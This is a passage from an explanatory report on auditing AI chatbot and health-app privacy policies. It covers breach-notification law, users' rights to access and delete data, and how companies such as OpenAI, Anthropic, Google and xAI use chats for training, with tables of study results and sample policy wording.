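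| Guo and Chen | The same 286 | The policy has a procedure for responding to an incident | 196 (69%) |

### How far to trust the rates

LaMonica's team asked about the company's response to a breach. That response might be to close a security hole or call the police without telling users. Reviewers could answer only yes or no, although other questions on the same list allowed "somewhat clear". So a policy with one vague sentence about breaches probably got the same "no" as a policy that didn't mention them.

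Yener and colleagues' checklist covers whether a policy mentions notifying users of breaches of health information, but they report that no app had a clear statement of what would happen. A policy that says "We will notify you where the law requires it" mentions notification but might not count as a clear statement. Their finding is therefore stronger evidence that the policies lack clear statements than that they never mention notification.

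Both samples are small, and the plausible ranges for their true rates overlap, at about 11% to 41% for the 34 health tools and up to 26% for the chatbots. If both groups had the same underlying rate, there would be about a one in 14 chance that none of the chatbots had a clear breach statement. We can't conclude that AI health chatbots are worse than older health tools, only that clear breach statements were uncommon in both groups.

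Of the 32 tools in LaMonica's review that collected health information, 27 had policies that made clear the company took reasonable steps to secure it, but far fewer explained what would happen if those steps failed.

The high Chinese rates probably owe a lot to a model privacy policy in the national standard behind the scale that Lin's team used. The model promises to tell users about a security incident, its possible effects and the company's response, so a company that copies it passes the breach item even if it has given breaches little thought. Consistent with this, Lin and colleagues found that the mental health apps' policies closely resembled those of ordinary apps.

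A few years earlier, Ni's team used the same scale on chronic disease apps, which scored 30% on telling users of a breach. The rise to 64% is too large to be chance. China's 2021 law requiring notices after breaches is a plausible cause, though different raters and a different kind of app could also explain part of the rise.

In the Chinese sample of 286 apps, 196 policies had a procedure for responding to incidents and 159 had one for notification, so at least 37 companies described how they would handle an incident without promising to tell anyone affected. Among the mental health apps, at least 50 of the 74 that described notifying users did not accept legal responsibility for incidents.

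Guo and Chen go too far in reading their figures as evidence that over half of the apps have set up security mechanisms and reporting procedures. A policy can describe a procedure that no one at the company could carry out. They acknowledge the same limit for encryption, which a company can promise without installing.

### No published rate for the large chatbots

Neither of the main studies of AI companies' policies reports whether the policies say users will be told of a breach. King and colleagues may have left this out because they drew their list mainly from the CCPA, which doesn't require a privacy policy to cover breaches.

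The "Data Security" category in Tao and colleagues' printed list has no attribute for breach notification. Its two attributes are storage and transfer, and transfer means passing personal data on, for example across a border. Nine of the ten policies got credit for transfer, but that doesn't show whether those companies would report a theft. The printed list is only part of the scheme, so anyone citing the study on breaches should check the full version in the dataset.

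To find out whether the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot promise to tell users of a breach, an auditor has to read the current documents, starting with the security section of the main policy. Searching only for "breach" can miss a promise, because companies also write "security incident" or "unauthorized access".

She should also check whom a promise covers. Companies that process data for business customers sign data processing addenda. The GDPR requires these contracts to commit the company to helping the customer meet its breach duties. A search of OpenAI's or Anthropic's site may therefore turn up a firm commitment in an addendum that doesn't apply to someone with a personal account.

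### What the law requires after a breach

Breach laws apply whether or not a company's policy mentions them. The table sets out three that matter for consumer services.

| Question | FTC Health Breach Notification Rule | GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 | California's breach law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty? | Companies outside HIPAA that offer personal health records, and some connected services | Any company under the GDPR that decides how and why to use the data | Businesses operating in California that hold computerized personal data |
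| When must the company tell users? | Someone acquires their identifiable health data, in unsecured form, without their authorization | The breach is likely to cause a high risk to them | Someone acquires unencrypted data of listed kinds, such as a name with medical information |
| How fast? | Without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovery | Without undue delay; no fixed number of days | Within 30 days of discovery, with limited exceptions |
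| Who else must hear? | The FTC; also the news media if the breach affects 500 or more residents of a state | The data protection regulator, within 72 hours where feasible, unless a risk is unlikely | The state attorney general, if the company notifies more than 500 Californians |

The FTC's rule dates from 2009, and the agency amended it in 2024 to clarify that it covers health apps. It applies to an electronic record of health information that can draw on more than one source and that the company manages for the individual. An app can meet this test easily. In 2021, the FTC gave the example of a blood sugar app that takes readings from the user and dates from her phone's calendar.

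Suppose a migraine app stores the symptoms a user types, can read sleep data from her watch, and sends her messages to an outside AI provider. The app is very likely to fall under the rule. If someone steals the messages from the provider, the notice reaches her in stages:

1. The provider has to tell the app's maker without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering the theft.
2. The maker then has to tell the user, again within 60 days of its own discovery. It can use email if she has chosen electronic contact, but has to add a text message, an in-app message or a banner.
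3. The notice has to cover what happened and when, the kinds of data involved, who acquired the data if the maker knows, what the user can do to protect herself, what the company is doing, and how to reach it.
4. If the breach affects 500 or more people, the maker tells the FTC at the same time as it tells users. For smaller breaches, it sends the FTC a yearly log.

Each company has its own deadline, so the user might wait close to 120 days. But if the provider counts as the maker's agent, the maker's deadline runs from the day the provider discovers the breach.

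The 2024 amendments to this rule state that a breach includes a company's own disclosure of health data without the user's authorization. The FTC had already taken that view in 2023 against the maker of the fertility app Premom, which, as Guo and Chen recount, paid a $100,000 civil penalty after sharing users' information with advertisers. An auditor who finds that a health app sends data to a company its policy doesn't mention may therefore have found a breach that the maker should have reported.

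Yener and colleagues write that most of the chatbots they reviewed typically fall under the FTC's rule. That seems right for symptom checkers and therapy apps, which keep a health record for each user. General chatbots are harder to classify. The rule seems to cover a health section where a user has connected her medical records, but if she only asks about a rash in an ordinary chat, the company could argue that her chat history isn't a health record.

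The GDPR gives a company 72 hours from becoming aware of a breach to notify the regulator. That deadline doesn't apply to telling users, whom the company has to inform only if the risk to them is high. Leaked therapy chats would probably meet that test, but a leaked list of email addresses might not. Even when the risk is high, the company needn't contact people individually if it had encrypted the data so that nobody else can read them, has since removed the danger, or would need disproportionate effort to send individual messages. In the last case, it has to make a public announcement instead. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to regulators only for high-risk breaches, so an auditor should check the current text.

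All 50 US states have breach laws, and many, like California's, apply only to listed types of data. California's list includes government identity numbers, medical information and an email address together with its password. A conversation about a divorce might contain nothing on the list, even with the user's full name attached. A companion app that keeps no health record could therefore have its chats stolen without either the FTC's rule or California's law requiring anyone to tell its users.

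### Whether leaving it out is a fault

Because the disclosure rules leave breach notice out, it would be wrong to report the 12 chatbots as violating the law on this point.

Yener and colleagues object that users who read nothing about breaches may not know their rights or protections if someone exposes their health information. This is true, but it's a fairly weak argument for putting the information in a privacy policy, because the breach notice gives users what they need to know when they need it.

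A better argument for including a breach statement is that there are gaps between the laws. If a companion app's maker promises in its policy to tell users about any theft of their chats, it takes on a duty that the breach laws may not impose and that the FTC can enforce. The statement is also useful before a breach. A user who knows the company will notify her by email has a reason to keep her address up to date and is less likely to fall for a fake breach warning sent by text message.

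In their guidelines, LaMonica's team similarly advises clinicians to check, before recommending an app, that its policy outlines how the maker will respond to breaches. That seems reasonable for therapy apps, where a leak could do the most damage. An auditor should record a missing statement as a gap in what users learn, and give little credit for "We will notify you of breaches as required by law", because the company would have to do that anyway.

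### A breach at OpenAI's analytics supplier

In November 2025, an attacker copied data from Mixpanel, an analytics firm that OpenAI used on its website for developers. Mixpanel discovered the intrusion on 9 November, told OpenAI that it was investigating, and sent OpenAI the affected data on 25 November. OpenAI published an account of the breach the next day and began notifying the people affected.

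According to OpenAI, the data could include names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers. The attacker did not get chats, passwords or payment details. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel.

OpenAI's privacy policy at the time did not commit the company to telling users about a breach. Its security section described commercially reasonable protections and warned that no internet transmission is completely secure. The policy listed web analytics services among the recipients of data but did not name Mixpanel, so some developers probably learned that Mixpanel had their details only because of the breach.

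The law may not have required OpenAI to contact these people individually. Names and email addresses without passwords are not on California's list, the data were not health records, and the breach probably did not pose the high risk that the GDPR requires. OpenAI told them anyway, though its policy had not promised to. A company that omits this promise may therefore still notify users, but it may also stay silent.

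Users still were not told until 17 days after Mixpanel discovered the breach, and for most of that time OpenAI did not have the affected data. A promise to notify users only of breaches in the company's own systems would not have covered this incident.

### What an adequate statement contains

An adequate statement tells users what kind of event will lead to a message, how the message will reach them, how soon, and what it will contain. It also covers suppliers. An invented example would be:

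"If anyone sees, copies or receives your chats or account details without your permission, we will email you and post a notice in the app within 30 days of finding out. We will do this even if the breach happened at a company that works for us. We will tell you what was exposed, when it happened, what we have done and what you can do. We will never ask for your password in that email."

This promise goes beyond the laws in the table because it covers chats on any subject and applies whatever the level of risk. A company's lawyers might resist it, since a missed deadline would then break a published promise as well as any breach law that applied. They could also point out that users may start to ignore warnings if they get one for every trivial mistake. An exception for data encrypted so that nobody else could read them would partly answer that objection without weakening the promise much.

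A yes or no is too coarse for the audit record, so the auditor should note beside the copied sentence whether it promises to notify users, gives a deadline, says how they will be notified and covers breaches at suppliers. The invented statement meets all four tests. "We will notify you of breaches as required by law" meets just the first, and a statement that only describes the company's incident response plan meets none.

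## Checking rights to see, correct and delete data

A user who learns of a breach, or who regrets what she typed, may want to see what data the company holds and have it erased. Privacy laws in Europe, California and China give her the right to do both and require companies to tell her so. Most recent policies mention these rights in some form, but fewer explain how to use them. Pressing "delete" may also leave several copies of a chat behind.

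### What a complete statement contains

For each right, a complete statement covers what the user can ask for, who has the right, how to ask, how soon the company will answer, and where to complain if it doesn't. An invented example for the right of access would be:

"Anyone with an account, in any country, can get a copy of their chats, uploaded files and saved memories by choosing Export in Settings. If you have no account, you can use the form linked here. We will send the copy within one month. If we don't, you can complain to your country's data protection regulator. We list all the regulators below."

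A policy is incomplete if it says only "Depending on where you live, you may have certain rights over your data," because the reader learns neither which rights exist nor whether she has them. Real policies can drift in this direction. Tao and colleagues found that xAI renamed its section for American states "Privacy rights and choices" and replaced "U.S. privacy laws" with "applicable privacy laws". That lets one section serve many countries, but the user has to work out which laws apply to her. A company can avoid this problem by giving every user the same rights.

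Under the GDPR, a company has one month to answer a request and can take two more if the request is complex, provided it tells the user within the first month. California allows 45 days, which a company can extend to 90. Article 13 of the GDPR does not require a policy to state the one-month deadline, but a user who doesn't know it can't tell when to complain.

Chatbots also raise questions about each right that a form with fixed fields does not.

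| Right | What the user gets | What a chatbot company should add |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A view or copy of her data | Whether this includes uploaded files, saved memories and conclusions the company has drawn about her |
| Correction | A fix for wrong data | Whether this covers the model's answers about her, or only her account and saved memories |
| Deletion | Erasure of her data | Which copies remain, and for how long |
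| Portability | A file that another service can read | The file format, and whether the file includes the chatbot's replies |
| Objection | An end to a particular use | Which uses she can stop, and which the company will continue |

The rights to access and portability are easy to confuse. A company could meet an access request with a PDF of every chat, but Amaral Cejas and colleagues note that a PDF does not satisfy the right to portability because another service can't easily import it.

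### Stated rights since 2013

The studies of health apps show companies describing rights more often over time, although the researchers asked different questions.

| Study | Policies examined | What counted as a yes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Unaddressed privacy risks in accredited health and wellness apps* | 53, for health apps accredited in the UK in 2013 | A way to view all data | 14 (26%) |
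| The same study | The same 53 | A way to ask for deletion | 15 (28%) |
| The same study | The same 53 | A way to edit data | 29 (55%) |
| Ni and colleagues | 33, for Chinese chronic disease apps in 2020 | A right of access | 16 (48%) |
| The same study | The same 33 | A method for using that right | 12 (36%) |
| The same study | The same 33 | A right to a copy | 5 (15%) |
| Wu and colleagues | 33, for Chinese mental health apps in 2020 | A list of users' rights, such as correction or deletion | 14 (42%) |
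| Lin and colleagues | 115, for Chinese mental health apps in 2025 | A right of access | 86 (75%) |
| The same study | The same 115 | A method for using that right | 70 (61%) |
| The same study | The same 115 | A right to a copy | 19 (17%) |

The British study, published in 2015, bases the percentages in its text on all 53 policies and those in its main table on 49. The table excludes four apps that sent no data anywhere and whose makers therefore had nothing to show or delete. This raises the rates for viewing and deletion to 29% and 31%. The researchers also found no policy that mentioned a right only to deny it. Companies that didn't offer a right didn't mention it, so an auditor who searches only for refusals will miss these omissions.

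The most comparable rows are those that require a method, and they rise from 26% in Britain in 2013 to 36% in China in 2020 and 61% in China in 2025. These figures do not describe one market, but the rise within China is better supported. Ni's and Lin's teams used the same items on different kinds of app, while Wu's and Lin's teams both studied mental health apps but asked different questions. Both comparisons show an increase, so neither the choice of app nor the choice of question easily explains it. China's 2021 privacy law is again a likely cause.

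Over the same period, the average score for users' rights on the scale both teams used rose from 31.2% to 55.8%. The score also covers how companies handle complaints and respond to requests, on which the earlier apps averaged 29% and 26% respectively.

The share of policies that mentioned a right to a copy of one's data rose only from 15% to 17%, although the 2021 law grants that right. Of the 19 mental health apps that mentioned it, 18 explained how to get the copy, so apps that fell short usually did so by leaving the right out. Without a copy, a right of access may give users only a profile page that shows their name and phone number.

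Lin and colleagues also found policies with a heading for the right to deletion and nothing under it. A search for "deletion" would count these as disclosures, and a hurried reader might too. An auditor should therefore copy the sentence that grants the right, not the heading.

### What the 470-policy study counted

Amaral Cejas and colleagues found that about 92% of app policies were missing mandatory GDPR content. They checked for 12 mandatory items, four of them about rights. The other eight cover transfers outside Europe, the recipients of data, the retention period, the purposes, the categories of data, whether the company collects data indirectly, what happens if the user withholds data, and contact details for a data protection officer. They treated seven more items as recommendations and did not count a missing one as a violation.

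A policy fails if it lacks any mandatory item that applies to it, so the failure rate depends heavily on the length of the list. If companies included each of 12 items 90% of the time, independently of the others, 72% of policies would fail. The default answers that the researchers gave their software also raise the rate. The results for individual items are more useful than the 92%.

| Rights the policy must state | When the software required them | Policies that left out at least one | Share of the policies to which the rule applied |
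|---|---|---|---|
| Access and correction, restriction, complaint to a regulator | Always | 303 | 64% of 470 |
| Erasure, objection, portability, withdrawal of consent | The company relies on consent | 245 | 63% of 391 |
| Objection | The company relies on its legitimate interests or a public task | 190 | 47% of 407 |
| Portability | The company relies on a contract | 101 | 28% of 361 |

The study calculates its percentages out of all 470 policies, so the last three look smaller, at 52%, 40% and 21%. Together, the four rights items accounted for 839 of the 1,905 violations.

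The 64% in the first row is mainly evidence that companies don't tell users they can complain to a regulator. The study doesn't report which right was missing from each policy, but it also checked a recommended item, the name of the regulator, which applied only if the policy mentioned the right to complain to one. The software marked that item "not applicable" for 289 policies. Those 289 must therefore have left out the right to complain, which accounts for all but 14 of the 303 failures. Some of them may also have left out users' right to see their data, but the 64% doesn't show how many.

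Article 13 of the GDPR requires every privacy policy to mention the right to erasure, but the software checked for it only when a company named consent as its legal basis. A policy that mentioned neither consent nor erasure would have passed this check.

The researchers collected the policies in November 2023 from the first page each store linked to and followed no further links, so they would have counted a European rights supplement on a separate page as missing. Of the 470 policies, 243 came from games and children's apps, and the study did not single out health or AI apps.

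For the always-required rights, 71% of the Google policies and 58% of the Apple ones failed. Chance would produce a gap this large only about one time in 500, although Amaral Cejas and colleagues conclude that Apple's and Google's stores do not differ significantly. The mix of apps may explain the gap, since games and children's apps made up 69% of the Google sample and 34% of the Apple one.

### Chatbots and companion apps

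All ten AI company policies that Tao and colleagues examined describe at least one way to see, edit or delete data. The study gave credit for a single option, so this doesn't show that any company covers every right. Only Anthropic's and Mistral's policies address people without an account, such as those who tried a chatbot without signing up. These people can't use a button in the settings. Deletion instructions are often in a supplement, not the main policy.

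The right to correction fits chatbots worst. If a chatbot falsely says that a doctor lost her license, no one can find the wrong entry and change it, as they could in a database, because a language model produces its answer by predicting one word after another. OpenAI explains this in the rights section of its policy. xAI promises "reasonable efforts" to correct inaccurate personal data in its chatbot's answers but adds that "it may not be feasible". This is probably an honest description of the technology, but it means that a policy can list the right to correction and offer little help to the person with the strongest reason to use it.

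Saved memories and inferred facts should be easier to correct if the user can see them. For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who had asked general chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Six were uncomfortable that a chatbot could draw wrong conclusions about them. One feared that if she asked about abortion out of curiosity and later had a miscarriage, her history would make the miscarriage look like an abortion. She could ask a company to correct that conclusion only if the company disclosed it in response to an access request.

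Some companion apps omit far more. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) studied Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi, chosen as the most used of more than 130 apps they listed. They report that Linky and Nomi did not give the information on rights that the GDPR requires, and that both said they could use data for "any purpose". HiWaifu was unclear about whether it shares messages with third parties, and Paradot about whether users can control tracking. Neither named its legal ground for these practices or explained how to use related rights, such as the right to object to tracking.

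The researchers searched the Irish and UK app stores, so the makers can hardly argue that they don't serve Europeans. But the policy review is a short addition to a study of how the apps' design keeps people engaged and spending, and the researchers quote few of the passages behind it. A reader can't tell whether Linky and Nomi had no rights section or an incomplete one, so anyone repeating the finding should check the two policies first.

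### Comparing the policy with the product

A company can promise a right but make it hard to use. Yener and colleagues checked the settings as well as the policies of 12 AI health chatbots and found that only three let users download their health data. With so few apps, the true rate for similar products could be anywhere from about 5% to 57%. The lack of a download button is not in itself a violation, since a company may handle requests by email, but users who have to write to someone and prove their identity are more likely to give up.

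Emailed requests can also fail. Lin and colleagues cite a German study in which app providers fulfilled only slightly more than half of emailed deletion requests.

An auditor can test the rights to see and delete data with her own account. She types an invented fact into a chat, uploads a file and requests a copy of her data. She checks whether the copy contains the fact, the file and any memory that the chatbot saved. She then deletes the chat and asks about the fact in a new one. If the chatbot repeats it, a saved memory probably remained after the chat was deleted. She should record the date of each request and reply. A clean result does not prove that the company erased anything from its servers, because she can see only what the company shows her.

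### What deletion does not reach

When a user deletes a chat, it disappears from her screen, but other copies may last longer. Each of those copies needs its own line in the audit record.

| Copy | What deletion does | What the policy should state |
|---|---|---|
| The company's live systems | Starts a delay before erasure, such as OpenAI's 30 days | The number of days |
| Backups | Nothing until the company overwrites them | The longest time this can take |
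| Chats flagged for safety or read by reviewers | Often nothing | How long the company keeps them, and whether they stay linked to the user |
| Saved memories | Depends on the product | Whether she has to delete them separately |
| Data at outside AI providers and analytics firms | Nothing, unless the company passes on the request | Whether it does so |
| Models that the company has already trained on the chat | Nothing | That deletion does not change them |

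The GDPR requires a company that erases a person's data to tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Few of the Chinese health apps promised to do this.

Data is hardest to delete from a trained model. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model so that it predicts text better. Each chat in the training data slightly changes some of those numbers, and nobody can afterwards identify which changes came from a particular user. If the company deletes the stored chat, later training runs can't use it, but the existing model stays the same. To be certain of removing the chat's influence, the company would have to train the model again without it, which is very expensive. Researchers are working on cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, that aim to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data.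 Kaleva and colleagues recommend developing these methods, along with tools that would let outsiders check whether a deletion worked.

It is unclear how much this matters to any one person. Most chats probably leave nothing in a model that anyone could recover, but studies cited by Tao and colleagues show that models do sometimes reproduce personal details from their training data. Where the company allows it, a user can prevent the problem by opting out of training before she types. Deleting a chat helps only if she does it before the company trains on it.

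### What users believe deletion does

Kaleva and colleagues interviewed 18 people who had strong reasons to care about deletion. All were assigned female at birth and aged 22 to 45, and half lived in states that ban abortion. In interviews of 60 to 90 minutes, the researchers asked how participants thought chatbot companies handle data, and asked hypothetical questions of those who had never deleted any data.

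Six participants had deleted chats. When asked how deletion works, participants mentioned the settings, customer support, closing the account, closing the browser, and telling the chatbot to delete the conversation. Closing a browser normally erases nothing from the company's servers. Telling the chatbot is riskier, because a language model can generate a confirmation when nothing has been deleted. One participant who thought she would have to type the request said she wouldn't be very confident that it had worked.

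Fifteen of the 18 participants expected the company to keep copies of their chats whatever they did. They may well be right about backups and flagged chats, at least for a while, though a company that keeps its promises would eventually erase an ordinary chat. Fourteen had deleted chats or said they would, out of embarrassment or concern for privacy, so at least 11 were willing to delete a chat while expecting the company to keep it. Deletion can still be useful because it hides a chat from anyone who shares the account. One participant had learned about a partner's health from a chatbot they both used.

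The researchers chose a small sample for variety, so 15 of 18 is not an estimate for all users. The interviews are better evidence of the kinds of mistakes people make. A company could correct several of these with a short notice beside the delete button: "This removes the chat from your history now and from our servers within 30 days. Backups may keep it for 60 days more. It does not remove saved memories, which you can delete in Settings, or change any model we have already trained."

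## Checking whether conversations are used to train models

Nobody can remove a chat from a model already trained on it, so users who object have to refuse before they type. They need a plain statement of whether the company trains on chats, but often find a sentence like "We use your data to improve our services." Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, points out that companies use "improve" to cover training new models, adjusting how a model behaves, building filters that detect abuse, and ordinary product development. An auditor should record "improve our services" as unclear, and count a sentence as disclosing training use only if it mentions models or training.

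A complete statement takes more room. An invented one would be:

"We train our models on your chats, and on files and photos you upload, unless you switch off Training in Settings. We never train on voice recordings or on anything from users under 18. We remove names, phone numbers and addresses before training, but the rest of a chat could still identify you. Switching Training off affects only new chats and does not change models we have already trained. We may still use chats that our safety filter flags to improve that filter. Reviewers read a small sample of chats whatever your setting."

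A company that sends chats to an outside AI provider needs one more sentence, on whether the provider trains on them too.

### Six developers and their defaults

King and colleagues concluded that all six large US developers appear to train on consumers' chats by default. This is least certain for Amazon, whose policies don't address the question, so their only evidence was a notice in the Nova chat window. For the other five, they had policies or help pages, often with "may" in the key sentence, and they assumed that a company trains on chats if it reserves the right to and never says that it doesn't. That is a sensible assumption for a user, but an auditor should write only that the company "reserves the right to train", because the wording doesn't prove that it does.

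The same default exists outside the United States. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the terms that six AI services, including DeepSeek and France's Mistral, showed EU consumers in November 2025, and also reported default training on user data. In the documents King and colleagues read, every company that mentioned the GDPR claimed "legitimate interest", a legal ground that lets a business use data it needs without consent, unless the person's rights outweigh that need. People can object to such uses, so a European policy should mention the right to object alongside the opt-out.

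The companies differ more in what data they use to train models. The table follows the text of King and colleagues' paper, which describes the documents as of May 2025.

| Company | Uploaded files and images | Voice | Identifying details | Users under 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | May use both | Not stated | No statement about removing them | Accounts from 13; no separate rule |
| Anthropic | Not stated | Not stated | May de-identify data | No accounts, but no age check |
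| Google | May use both | May use it | No statement about removing them | Trains on 13- to 18-year-olds' data only if they agree |
| Meta | Photos and captions posted on its other services | Not stated | No statement about removing them | Accounts from 13; no separate rule |
| Microsoft | Images only, after an attempt to remove metadata and blur faces | May use it | Removes names, phone numbers, addresses and similar details | Does not train on signed-in users under 18 |
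| OpenAI | May use both | Not stated | May de-identify data | Accounts from 13; no separate rule |

Besides chats, Microsoft trains on data from Bing, MSN and interactions with its ads, and Meta trains on posts from its social networks, though not on private messages. Someone who never uses either company's chatbot may therefore still contribute to its models.

King and colleagues' tables contradict their text in several places. The tables list Google as not training on uploaded images, but the text includes it among three companies that may. The tables also show Amazon as refusing accounts to 13- to 18-year-olds, but the text groups it with the companies that accept them and therefore probably train on their chats. The paper's headline finding, that four of the six companies appear to train on children's chats, depends on the text being right about Amazon. It also counts Google, which asks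 teenagers first.

The text and table are also inconsistent about opt-outs. The two companies without a clear way to refuse are Google and Meta in the text, but Amazon and Meta in the table. The table is probably more accurate for Google, because Christakis found a Gemini setting that stops training, although it has a drawback.

### When the default changes

Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on a consumer's chats only if the user had explicitly agreed or had submitted feedback on an answer. In August it announced that it would train unless the user refused, and the new terms took effect on 28 September. Existing users saw the choice on the screen for accepting the terms, and anyone who accepted without switching off "Help Improve Claude" agreed to training. New users see the choice during sign-up. Christakis considers this one of the more visible opt-outs among the services he studied,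 which is fair, since most companies leave theirs in a settings menu. It is still a weaker form of agreement than the one it replaced, because people who tap through without reading now have their chats used for training.

If a user reopens an old conversation after accepting Anthropic's new terms, her current training setting applies to it. That setting also determines how long Anthropic keeps her chats, although deleting a conversation overrides the longer retention period.

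Articles from before the change still describe Anthropic as the company that doesn't train on chats. A footnote in King and colleagues' otherwise careful paper mistakenly describes Anthropic as moving from opt-out to opt-in, although the main text correctly reports the reverse. The terms are easy to confuse because a user whom the company has enrolled automatically is sometimes called "opted in by default". An audit record is less likely to repeat the mistake if it uses "trains unless the user refuses" or "trains only if the user agrees".

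Tao and colleagues found that OpenAI added clearer disclosures and more user controls over training after Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT. They also noticed that Anthropic had renamed its "Notice on Model Training" the "Non-user Privacy Policy", so readers who search for the old title, which King and colleagues cite, may not find it.

### What an opt-out leaves in place

Christakis compared the policies, help pages and settings of five chatbots between 1 and 23 February 2026, looking only at ordinary consumer accounts held by adults. Four of the five companies trained on conversations by default. DeepSeek's policy allowed training but did not make the default clear.

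| Chatbot | How to refuse | What the user loses | What still allows training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Switch off "Improve the model for everyone", or use a temporary chat | Nothing; past chats stay visible | A thumbs-up or thumbs-down, for that whole conversation |
| Gemini | Switch off "Keep Activity", or use a temporary chat | Saved chats; Google keeps new ones for up to 72 hours only | Submitted feedback |
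| Claude | Switch off "Help Improve Claude", or use an incognito chat | Nothing stated | Chats that safety filters flag, for safety purposes |
| Grok | Separate settings on X and on grok.com, or a private chat | Nothing stated | A thumbs-up or thumbs-down, for that whole conversation |
| DeepSeek | The policy mentions a right to refuse but no clear path | Not described | Not described |

Most people would not expect that giving feedback can override their choice to turn off training. If a ChatGPT user has switched training off but clicks thumbs-up on one answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Christakis found that xAI, Grok's developer, explains the same rule on a help page but not beside the setting. He counts "at least two" companies with such an override. His notes suggest that Google may be a third, since it promises not to train on Gemini conversations with activity switched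 off only if the user submits no feedback. He recommends that companies drop the override or show an unavoidable notice before it takes effect. A line of text under the thumbs-up button would be enough for that notice.

Gemini's opt-out has a different fault. Someone who returns to the same conversation for weeks, perhaps to follow a course of treatment, has to choose between keeping that history and staying out of training. OpenAI's setting doesn't affect chat history, so a service can let users opt out of training and still keep their conversations.

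Safety exceptions are harder to object to, because a company that couldn't learn from abusive chats would find it difficult to detect new ones. Tao and colleagues summarize Anthropic's exception as saying that the company will use flagged conversations for model training. The help page that Christakis quotes is narrower and covers internal trust-and-safety models, harmful content detection, policy enforcement and safety research. An auditor should copy the exact sentence, since "used for training" and "used to train the abuse filter" are different disclosures.

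Terms of use can also conflict with an opt-out. Since 15 January 2026, X's terms have counted prompts and answers as user content that X may use "for any purpose", including training. According to Christakis, this appears to undercut the setting that lets Grok users refuse. Zhan and colleagues, who found similar licenses at romantic AI services, argue that such rights nullify the opt-outs. That seems too strong, because even with a license to use the content, a company that trained on chats after promising a user it wouldn't would be breaking a published promise. The audit record should contain both the terms and the opt-out promise.

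An opt-out set for one product may not cover another from the same company. OpenAI and Anthropic promised not to train models on data from the health sections they launched in January 2026, but a question about a rash typed into an ordinary chat falls under the company's general default for training.

These settings can change without much notice. The table shows them as of February 2026, so an auditor should open each settings page and take a screenshot of the default setting for a new account.

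### Human reviewers

Many people would mind a stranger reading their chat more than a model learning from it. Human review is separate from training, so a policy can be clear about training and still not disclose whether people read the chats.

King and colleagues found that only Google and OpenAI discuss using people to review chats for model training. Christakis reports that all five companies he examined reserve the right for staff to read conversations. The findings differ mostly because he also counted reading for safety, security incidents and customer support. Refusing training doesn't stop those other reviews. An auditor should therefore ask whether people read chats for training or for other purposes, and whether the opt-out affects either.

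Google gives the bluntest warning, asking Gemini users not to enter anything they "wouldn't want a reviewer to see". Christakis treats this as a model of openness, but the page he quotes is a help page, the Gemini Apps Privacy Hub, that a user could easily never open. He also notes European regulators' objection that a company can't pass its duty to protect data on to users by telling them to be careful what they type.

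Companies say less about which chats reviewers see. They refer to a "limited" number of staff or "some" chats, and users can't find out whether theirs were reviewed. Google and Anthropic detach chats from users' accounts before review, but some chats contain information that identifies the user. King and colleagues cite reporters who interviewed contract workers reviewing chats for Meta. The workers said they routinely saw identifying information, and the reporters identified at least one person from the material.

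Review can also lengthen storage. Anthropic keeps chats flagged by its safety filters for up to two years and the filters' numerical scores for up to seven, so a record that a chat was flagged can remain long after the chat is deleted. Christakis found no separate storage period for reviewed chats at OpenAI, xAI or DeepSeek.

### Smaller services

Beyond the large chatbots, companies often leave training out of their policies or mention it without offering a way to refuse.

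| Study | Policies examined | What counted as a yes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | 10, from nine AI companies in 2025 | The policy describes an opt-out from training | 3 (30%) |
| The same study | The same 10 | The policy specifies the type of data used for training | 5 (50%) |
| Zhan and colleagues | 6, for romantic AI services | The user has any way to refuse | 3 (50%) |
| Georgiou and colleagues | 15 of 25 mental health and coaching apps in 2026, those that mention AI or training | The policy covers training at all | 8 (53%) |
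| Cybernews | 500, from AI companies in 2026 | The company clearly discloses whether it trains on user data | 37% |

The three policies in the first row are OpenAI's two and Mistral's. The count understates how many companies let people refuse. Anthropic's policy at the time described training only with the user's agreement, so Anthropic had little reason to describe an opt-out. xAI wasn't counted either, although Zhan and colleagues found that Grok's policy described a settings switch. They also read the separate European version, which may explain the difference. Mistral trained on free users' chats but not paying users', a distinction that checklists tend to overlook.

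Three of the six romantic services let users refuse to have their conversations used for training. Grok has a switch, users of China's Zhumengdao have to write to the company, and Maoxiang offers both options. Replika, Nomi and Xingye disclose in their policies that they may use what people write to train or improve their systems, but they provide no way to refuse. This matters more than it would in an office tool because people use these services for something like a relationship. The six services were picked for popularity and region, so the 50% figure can't be reliably generalized to the hundreds of other companion apps.

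Georgiou and colleagues sorted mental health apps by what they disclose about training AI on user content. Noah, Pi, 7 Cups and Youper disclose that they do this, while Stoic and Wysa state that they don't. BetterUp excludes only the training of general-purpose models. Replika excludes only the training of other companies' models, and it trains its own safety algorithms on anonymized portions of messages. The other seven, including Headspace, Rosebud and Aura, mention AI but not training.

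An auditor has to ask who does the training, because each of the two partial promises covers only one party. "We do not allow third parties to train on your data" can be true of an app whose maker trains on every message. An app that builds no models can promise not to train, but that promise doesn't bind its outside provider unless their contract also forbids training. Aura names Anthropic as its provider but doesn't mention training, so its users know who receives their messages but not whether either company may train on them.

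In the Cybernews ranking, 42% of the 500 companies did not disclose whether they train on user data and another 21% were vague about it. The total, 63%, is close to the 65% that were unclear about retention, but most of those were vague and few said nothing. The most likely reason is that the GDPR's list of required disclosures includes retention but not training, so template policies have a clause on retention and none on training. If that is right, a rule like Connecticut's, which names training, should fairly quickly reduce the number of companies that say nothing about it, though perhaps by moving them into the vague group.

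### Whether users take the choice

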